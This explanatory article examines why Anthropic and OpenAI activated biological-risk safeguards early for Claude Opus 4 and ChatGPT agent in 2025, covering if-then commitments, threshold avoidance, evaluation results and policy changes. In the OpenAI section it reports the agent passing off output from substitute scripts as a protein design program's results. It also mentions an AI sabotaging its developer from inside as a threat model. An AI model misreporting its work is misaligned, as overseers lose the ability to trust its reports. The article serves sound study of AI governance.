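# Why frontier AI developers sometimes activate safeguards early instead of avoiding capability thresholds

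## What is precautionary activation, and why is it surprising?

Precautionary activation means switching on the safeguards for a dangerous AI capability before establishing that the model has that capability. Two frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, did this in 2025. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July, when it released ChatGPT agent. Each worried that its new model might help a person with little training make a biological weapon, but said it had not shown that the model could. Both had a reason to conclude that their models were below the capability threshold, because under their own published rules they would then not have needed the extra safeguards.

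### If-then commitments

Those rules are if-then commitments, which are promises to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, gives an example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A would-be attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If a model could coach that person to a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 percent), the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without its protections. A developer that cannot do both should not release the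 model, or even store it.

A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers these duties. Models below it face no extra requirements, which Karnofsky thought would appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. People who expect it soon can expect safeguards just as soon, and people who expect it late or never have agreed to little more than some testing.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and other companies have since written their own. The frameworks began as voluntary documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they differ in how they define thresholds, how often developers test, and how much buffer they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold.

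### The incentive to stay below

The company that makes an if-then commitment also runs the test, judges the result and pays for the safeguards, which can be expensive. Classifier guards are separate models that read inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous content. They use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic expected its stronger security standard alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The company may also have to delay a release until the safeguards are ready. It avoids all of this if it finds that the model is below the threshold, whether or not the finding is correct.

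Threshold avoidance means keeping a model officially below a capability threshold through the choice of how to test it, interpret the results or define the threshold. A developer can test late, so that the model is already in use before anyone learns what it can do. It can make little effort to draw out the model's best performance in tests. It can interpret the results generously, treating a high score as reassuring. Or it can redefine the threshold so that the model's abilities no longer meet it.

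Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside critic, thought he saw some of this in June 2025, after Anthropic's activation and before OpenAI's. His *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were failing to bring out their models' full capabilities in testing, and that they usually did not explain why results that often looked strong, especially in biology and cyber, should count as evidence of safety.

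Avoidance is hard to prove, though, because a developer can have innocent reasons for the same changes. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists three examples from October 2024. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It replaced specific testing rules, including a sixfold safety buffer, with general ones. It also turned a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had crowded out better tests, that fixed methods went out of date, and that replication at the level first chosen did not warrant the stronger safeguards. Those explanations may well be right, and the same revision made one rule more demanding by requiring Anthropic to argue affirmatively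 that a model was far enough from a threshold. But a company trying to escape a burdensome rule could have made the first three changes too, and a reader can't tell from the log which motive was behind them.

Karnofsky, who worked full-time on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, felt the pressure that the theory predicts. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He was writing about thresholds higher than the biological one at issue in 2025, and he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

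This is why the 2025 decisions need explaining. Both companies had unclear test results, which are the easiest kind to interpret in the model's favor, but they treated the uncertainty as a reason to activate safeguards.

### Crossed, not ruled out, treated as crossed

Accounts of these decisions often run together three different statements.

"The model has crossed the threshold" is a finding about the model. It needs positive evidence that the model can do the dangerous thing.

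When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it means it has not shown with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. This may be because the model is dangerous or because the tests are poor, so the statement does not mean that crossing is likely.

A developer that says it is treating a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold is describing a decision about safeguards. The decision is precautionary activation if the developer made it because it cannot rule out the capability or wants practice with the safeguards before it needs them, but not if it made it because it has found the capability.

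Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether the model required the stronger safeguards but could not rule it out, and was applying them as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* is less exact about the evidence. OpenAI "decided to treat" the launch as having reached its threshold while lacking "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. A company can lack definitive evidence and still think the capability quite probable, so the wording does not show how worried OpenAI was.

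Press and readers had trouble keeping the statements apart. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4 as "reaching ASL-3", then reports in the next sentence that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article was confused about how a model reaching ASL-3 differed from one being treated as if it had. The confusion comes partly from Anthropic's terminology. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and under the 2023 policy the term could describe a model as well as its safeguards. Since October 2024 it has meant only the safeguards. ASL-3 is thus a package of protections against misuse and theft, and a model can run under it without having reached the capability threshold that requires it.

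Treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold changes what the developer must prove. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) says a developer can show that a system is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. A company that activates safeguards early gives up the first argument for that model and has to rely on the second, so any weakness in its safeguards weakens its whole case for release. Within about three months of Anthropic's decision, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were also saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

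### What the rules required, and who decided

The two companies' rules dealt with doubt differently. Version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required Anthropic to show that a model was safe enough for ordinary safeguards. Its biological threshold was part of a broader one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use such a weapon.

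Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. If so, it had to make a four-part case for keeping the model under the baseline safeguards, ASL-2. It had to map the likely routes to harm and run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw out those skills, even from a version without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast whether the results would get worse before the next round of tests.

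If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, the policy required it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". That meant applying ASL-3 and then checking that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4. A footnote anticipated a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

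The policy also allowed Anthropic to apply safeguards that the rule did not require. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic must apply higher safeguards when it has not yet found a model to be far enough below a threshold, and that the RSP also "allows us to err on the side of caution". Anthropic had most of its discretion one step earlier, when judging whether a model was "sufficiently" below the threshold. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so the decision depended heavily on how Anthropic interpreted that word. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the judgement. They had to share a decision to deploy with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, but did not need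 approval from either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. Under the framework, the group weighs all the evidence in a "holistic judgment" and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research.

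OpenAI's framework has no explicit rule for cases where OpenAI can neither confirm nor rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under the closest provision, if a model appears likely to cross one, OpenAI will start preparing safeguards before any formal finding, but it doesn't promise to apply them at that stage. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, reads the framework more strictly and says that once OpenAI said the model might have High capability, it was supposed to meet the High standard. That fairly describes what followed from OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High, but the framework's text does not show that OpenAI had to make that decision. The framework permitted precautionary activation, whereas Anthropic's policy required it once Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold.

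The chief executive of OpenAI, or someone they designate, has final authority. That person appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and can act without it, though the board may reverse the decision. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, conclude that the framework requests some evaluations but does not require any. Their reading is severe because it gives little weight to how embarrassing it would be to openly break a published promise. But they are right that the framework leaves the chief executive free to decide against the safeguards, so the rules are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's choice to apply them.

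Both documents also let the company relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. These were the rules in mid-2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds.

### A cost comparison

If the rules left this much to judgement, the explanation has to include what each company stood to gain and lose. The comparison below is this reference's own simplification, and neither framework contains it. A developer activates safeguards early when

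**A < p × H + R + G**

- **A** is the remaining cost of the safeguards, including any delay to the release. Money the developer has already spent on them does not count.
- **p** is the chance that the dangerous capability is present.
- **H** is the loss the developer expects from releasing a model with that capability unprotected. It counts harm to others that the developer cares about for its own sake, as well as damage to the company.
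- **R** is the effect of early activation on the developer's reputation.
- **G** is its legal effect.

R and G can each be negative. Customers may admire a cautious company or avoid one that has just said its product could be dangerous. Declaring a risk may help a developer show a court or regulator that it took care, or it may give them evidence that the developer knew of a hazard.

When a developer says it cannot rule out that its model has crossed a capability threshold, it means only that p, the probability that the model has crossed, is not close enough to 0. Saying that the model has crossed would mean putting p close to 1. Activating safeguards early can therefore make sense at a fairly low p if H, the potential harm, is large, and a developer that takes precautions need not believe its model is dangerous.

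H should include harm to others because people at these companies talk as if it matters to them. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe biological harm, but who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive mitigations. A public remark at a product launch is weak evidence of motive, but leaving harm to others out of H would assume that it plays no part in these companies' decisions.

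A company's own promises matter mainly through R. Karnofsky writes that if-then commitments depended on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they had publicly linked to safety, and never on being ironclad.

The formula assumes that safeguards remove all of H, which no real safeguards do. It also treats p as something the developer discovers, but the developer estimates p from tests that it designs, schedules and interprets itself. Late or weak testing keeps the estimate low, and redefining the threshold changes which event p is the probability of. A company that expects A to be very large has a reason to gather little evidence, and its decision may then look sound by its own estimates.

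## What did Anthropic do when it released Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

### The plan came before the tests

The plan to use ASL-3 dates from the release of Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025. Anthropic had judged that model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2. That threshold, described above, is significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical education. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic compares what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do using the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have money and up to a year, but no initial specialist expertise.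 Anthropic admits in a footnote that this comparison "is hard to make in practice".

Anthropic already had some worries about Sonnet 3.7. Its bioweapons tests had measured an uplift of about 2.1 times, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary from the time of the launch, and the company expected its next models to approach or cross the threshold. After Sonnet 3.7 launched, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model with ASL-3 even if it had not established that the model needed it. Anthropic said it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before it might have to, and to start early on refining them through use.

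Neither reason depends on how dangerous Opus 4 turned out to be, and Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on how much the tests mattered. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's public announcement, says that the company "proactively decided" on ASL-3 in the lead-up to the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the two new models, says that being unable to rule out the threshold "led to our precautionary decision". Both can be true, since the policy still called for a formal decision once the results were in. But a company that had already chosen to build the safeguards had less to gain from interpreting those results as ruling out the threshold.

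### What the tests found

Anthropic distinguishes between tests that can rule a capability out and tests that can rule it in. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. Ruling a capability in takes much more evidence, typically from a trial with human participants. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests, and a high score on one shows only that the test can't rule the capability out. The process was therefore much more likely to end in "cannot rule out" than in "has crossed the threshold".

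Some of Anthropic's choices made it harder to avoid a capability threshold. It tested versions of the model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the safety training that might make them refuse. In the report for its decision-makers, it included the best scores that any version achieved. A second internal team then criticized that report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ruled on it.

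The test that most closely matched the threshold's wording was an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful. Groups of eight to ten outside contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants also had Claude, with its safeguards removed and its extended reasoning mode and research tool available. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for Anthropic and none for six other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

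The control group scored an average of 25 percent (±13 points), compared with 42 percent (±11) for people using Sonnet 4 and 63 percent (±13) for people using Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at 5 times.

Opus 4's result was thus within the limit Anthropic had set, and Anthropic could have used it to justify staying at ASL-2. Instead, it called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems fair for such a small trial. If we take the margins of error at face value, a control average of 12 percent would push the uplift above 5 times, while a control average of 38 percent and an Opus 4 average of 50 percent would lower it to 1.3. The measured uplift also depends on the grading. Under an updated version of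 Deloitte's rubric, Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53 times instead of the 2.1 first reported.

More reassuringly, every participant in the trial made critical errors, with or without the model. Anthropic also considers written exercises much weaker evidence than tests under real-world conditions, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the persistence of a real attacker.

The automated tests gave mixed results as well.

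| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 (best of five attempts) | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 (success within five attempts) | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
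| Laboratory-skills benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three parts | Nearing human level |

The most striking results came from the virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with outside biosecurity specialists to test whether a model with access to tools could work through many connected steps. On the first task, Opus 4 scored above Anthropic's threshold for ruling the capability in. On the second, it scored in a middle range that calls for more evaluation. Anthropic wrote only that these scores increased "our level of concern". One automated task is weak evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory, so Anthropic had good reason not to announce that the model had crossed the capability threshold. Still, the first score makes the activation of safeguards look less purely precautionary than the company's summary suggests.

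By contrast, Opus 4 did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable, however. Some tests were no longer informative. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 4 beat the average expert score of 22.1 percent, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had cleared for ASL-2.

Outside experts also red-teamed the models, probing them in conversation. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days testing various scenarios. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's external partners said that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. That may be the most worrying evidence, but it is also the hardest for an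 outsider to assess, because Anthropic published only a summary. It keeps some of its thresholds and results private because it considers them sensitive.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was blunter in public. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a *Time* interview in which he raised the possibility of someone using the model to make a pandemic virus and said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". "Might" is tentative, but the remark suggests that Anthropic's leaders saw more than a remote chance that the model had this capability.

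### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough on Sonnet 3.7 to need stronger safeguards. Its 1.70-fold uplift was well under the 2.8-fold threshold. Deloitte's red-teamers found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less capable than Opus 4.

The case for clearing Sonnet 4 had gaps. The uplift trial used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was "likely less capable" than the one it released. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores were above 0.50, too high to rule the capability out but too low to rule it in. Anthropic noted that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but that only meant it had not been shown to be dangerous, and the policy required a case that it was far enough below CBRN-3. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic made the stronger claim that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern,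 which is hard to reconcile with the virology scores. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 performed differently, which gave Anthropic a real basis for treating them differently. But it was also more cautious about doubtful results for Opus 4, which it had already planned to protect. It considered an Opus 4 score on the acceptable side of its line too close to the line, yet accepted Sonnet 4 scores in the uncertain zone. A general policy of caution under uncertainty would not explain both decisions.

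### A provisional decision, with ASL-4 ruled out

Anthropic described the activation as precautionary and provisional. If it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed CBRN-3, it could remove or adjust the protections and go back to ASL-2. It gave no date for making that determination.

The decision was also narrower than the label CBRN-3 suggests. Anthropic relied on British and American government bodies to test Opus 4 for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and ran no such tests itself. The classifier guards it switched on covered only biological weapons at first.

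Anthropic also had to rule out the need for ASL-4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, covers models that could substantially help state weapons programs with moderate resources. Anthropic defines such help as bringing a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed program.

Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 fell well short of this. On questions about unusual biological engineering, the model averaged 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference within the margins of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the cutoff for ruling out the capability. A bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days with several versions of the model and thought it unlikely to give other experts a substantially concerning amount of help.

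The conclusion is plausible, since the threshold is much higher, but the evidence for it was thin. Anthropic called its work on ASL-4 threats preliminary and treated the engineering questions as only a weak signal, because nobody knew what a passing score would be. Much of the case rested on Opus 4 doing no better than Sonnet 3.7 on these tests and on one expert's opinion.

### The change to the security standard

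Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 required it to defend against. This drew more criticism than the activation itself.

Anthropic changed a footnote in its security policy so that it covered fewer insider threats. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, the company promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Both versions listed "internal employees" among the people who might try to steal the model's weights.

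The new footnote also defines sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights, rather than by their skill. A basic insider has no persistent or temporary access to these systems. Anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, is a sophisticated insider and therefore out of scope.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. The same security standard applies to a threshold for automating AI research, where Anthropic said the main concern is an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which generally does not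 require theft.

Critics were unconvinced. Anthropic had not said how many employees had such access or could request it, and outsiders later guessed anywhere from about 50 to 3,000. Whatever a novice attacker's most likely route, thieves might take the weights for commercial reasons and spread them widely. Criminal groups also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against its own privileged staff may struggle to stop hackers using their credentials.

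The timing of the rule change made critics more suspicious. The policy required ASL-3 security once Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If the company reached that point before 14 May and could not meet the older rule on insiders, it would have been in breach until it changed the rule. No one has shown that this happened. The policy allowed temporary measures that gave equivalent protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and Anthropic may have met the old rule but found it too burdensome to maintain. The company also had some protection against privileged staff. It reported that employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and that this access expired automatically.

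Even some of the critics thought Anthropic's protections were better than its rivals'. They believed the best OpenAI and Google models of the time were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to be over the threshold but had much weaker safeguards.

A developer can reduce the burden of an if-then commitment by keeping its model below the threshold or by requiring less of itself once the model reaches it. The footnote did the second, which lowered A, the remaining cost of the safeguards in the comparison above. But it probably did not determine Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic had planned to use ASL-3 before it made the change, and the rule on insiders was a small part of a program with more than 100 security controls.

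### The promise to define ASL-4

In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. That commitment included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to the next level. Lovely reported that Anthropic released Opus 4 without having published these evaluations.

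An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision, which changed what the safety levels meant. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes need the board's approval. After Lovely published the article, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

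According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic explicitly dropped the promise in March 2025, about seven weeks before the release. Anthropic explained that keeping it would add "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its web page about policy updates, Anthropic mentioned the new promise but not the old one.

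Lovely was right that Anthropic had weakened the commitment, and someone who read only the web page would have missed the change. Anthropic had, as it said, defined the thresholds, so it could state what it was ruling out for Opus 4. But it had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards. If the tests had not ruled out those thresholds, Anthropic would have been committed to providing protections it had not described.

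### Later Claude models

Anthropic's history of its policy, last updated on 26 May 2026, does not record any withdrawal of the Opus 4 safeguards or any final finding on whether the model needed them.

Whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold became less important as new models arrived, because a developer that already applies the safeguards for a threshold has little practical reason to keep asking whether its models have crossed it. The *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, which covers an updated version released in August 2025, lists tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and the ASL-3 tests as additional. A later system card includes a virology uplift trial aimed at ASL-4 and red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Its biological tests no longer include the weapons-planning trial that had mattered so much for Opus 4.

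The policy, as rewritten in February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological risks, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the higher threshold, saying the new version would "better track the threat model of concern".

By late 2026 the lower threshold was no longer much in dispute. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached it. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. The difficult judgements were now about the higher thresholds, where Karnofsky had described the pressure to find that a model falls short.

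## What did OpenAI do when it released ChatGPT agent?

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. ChatGPT agent was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had been predicting for months that one of its models would soon reach that threshold.

### The warning in June

The most prominent prediction came on 18 June, when OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High, and described the safeguards it was preparing. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. OpenAI had released o3, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, in April. Heidecke was worried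 about novices copying biological threats that experts already understand, and did not think models could yet help create entirely new ones.

OpenAI had given similar warnings twice before. In February it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rates the tool Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The older version of the framework then in force let OpenAI deploy a model only if the risk was Medium or lower after safeguards. Even so, OpenAI wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It repeated the phrase in April in its assessment of o3, and added that it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

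In June the company also explained that, given the stakes, it wanted to prepare without waiting for proof. It acknowledged that its tests relied on hard-to-check assumptions about how people would make biological weapons and could not definitively predict misuse. OpenAI had already put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, which it considered below High, and used the experience to improve its software and its procedures for human review. Like Anthropic, it was working on the safeguards before it had a model it thought might need them.

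### What the tests found

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with a web browser the model could operate and a terminal where it could run code. It came from the same family as o3, so o3 is the natural comparison. For many of the biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version without refusal training.

Internet access made the scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds an answer online can score well without having the skill being tested.

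SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, supplied a test of 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The agent did no better than earlier models. It beat the human average of 40 percent, but so did GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released more than a year before. Because every model beat the human average, that threshold can't help distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

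On another test, the agent had to find the error in a published laboratory protocol and explain how to fix it. Its score on these 108 questions was the highest of any model, but below both the 42 percent scored by the median of 19 scientists with PhDs and their consensus score of 54 percent. In April, OpenAI had reported a score of 43 percent for o3, just above the median scientist. It lowered that figure in July after doing more to remove the effect of answers available online. OpenAI therefore treated the agent as High even though it scored below the median scientist, after keeping o3 below High when o3 appeared to score above that level.

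A set of multiple-choice questions tested tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. The agent scored between 63 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and 80 percent, the experts' score when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. OpenAI's o3 had also scored in this range in April, and in August it was still the company's best model on this test.

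These results gave OpenAI little reason to treat the two models differently. The outside testers gave it more.

Eight people from SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it did better. The agent also failed on hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. On ten very difficult questions whose answers were scattered through the scientific literature, it got 4 right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten attempts. With so few questions, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right by luck about one time in twenty, and SecureBio had picked questions that suited a model good at searching. On two other sets of questions the agent did worse than o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began to answer after a single short burst of reasoning.

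SecureBio also gave the agent longer tasks, with uneven results. It wrote nearly perfect code for a routine DNA design problem and partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen. When it could not run a protein design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the agent found that it could handle background knowledge, experimental planning and practical help in one conversation, whereas earlier models had needed the work split up. According to OpenAI, SecureBio thought the agent's ability to combine sources gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to an attacker. This is the best evidence that the agent was more than o3 with a new interface, though it rests more on expert judgement than on test scores.

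OpenAI invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It answered knowledge questions nearly as well as a specialist but was less reliable when using tools. OpenAI published no comparable rating for o3, so the score does not show how the agent compared with o3.

The experts' comments are more useful than their score. They expected the agent to help most with people who had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and good judgement, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice. Much of this evidence fits the High threshold poorly, because that threshold is about novices. It fits better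 with a scenario that OpenAI added to its safeguards plan before the launch, in which a model helps experts make known biological weapons.

OpenAI did run a trial with novices, but they used ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on a quiz about a toxin was 50.5 percent with the agent and 44.7 percent without it. On a quiz about a bacterium, it was 36.9 percent with the agent and 37.8 percent without it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect and concluded that there wasn't one. This result is mildly reassuring about the product people could buy, but the trial did not measure what a novice could do with the model if the safeguards failed, which Anthropic had tried to measure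 for Opus 4.

OpenAI also had to consider its higher threshold, Critical, which covers helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tried to use the unprotected model this way. They rated none of their conversations as Critical. The model could summarize published work effectively, but they found no significant uplift over existing resources in designing new threats.

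### The argument from small steps

OpenAI argued that the agent was somewhat better than its earlier models, which had already been on the cusp of the High threshold, but it did not claim that any of these results put the agent over it. OpenAI wrote that each recent improvement might look minor alone, but that collectively "steps like these can move the model across" the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the release as High, and OpenAI did so.

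This argument addresses a weakness in if-then commitments. A developer that compares each new model only with the previous one can find every difference too small to matter and still end up far over the threshold after many releases. Anthropic took something like this risk when it kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because it judged that the model had not improved enough on Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's reasoning would have favored more caution in that case.

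The argument applies to ChatGPT agent, though, only if the earlier models were close to High and the agent was more capable than they were. OpenAI gave outsiders little evidence for checking how close the earlier models were. It compared the agent's scores with human experts' scores but did not say which scores would indicate High. The evidence that the agent was more capable is better but narrow, since the gains were mostly in literature search and multi-part tasks.

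The argument also doesn't show when a developer should act. If a small improvement took the agent over the line, o3 must have been just short of it, and OpenAI could have made nearly the same argument for o3 in April. Something other than the size of the improvement must explain why OpenAI acted in July.

### Why not o3?

An outside critique published the week after the launch accepted that the agent might significantly help novices, but argued that OpenAI had not ruled this out for its earlier models either. By then, o3 was known to have outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had not explained why such a model would not meaningfully help a novice. The critique also objected that OpenAI never made clear how its test results translated into risk, or which results OpenAI would consider worrying.

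OpenAI had given a partial answer in April, before the criticism was made. It wrote that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that the risk was limited because those experts already knew so much. That explains why helping experts did not make o3 High, but not why a model that could troubleshoot experiments about as well as many specialists would be of little use to a novice. One possible reason is that a novice may not be able to carry out good advice, as the experts who tried the agent suggested, but that would apply to the agent as well.

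By July OpenAI had become more worried about its models helping experts, a risk it had played down in April. It called this "an additional concerning scenario" and took steps against it before the launch. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, was firmer than the formal assessment. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes him as saying that "the risk is very real". He also said that the idea that models only repeat what a search engine can find "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was. He thought that without safeguards the agent could narrow the knowledge gap between novices and specialists. These remarks suggest that people at OpenAI put p, the chance that the dangerous capability was present, well above zero. But Barak did not say that their view of o3 had been different.

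The product had changed too. The agent could use a browser and run code, and OpenAI expected it to reach more users than Operator, its earlier browsing tool. These changes were reasons for more caution even if the underlying model was no better at biology than o3.

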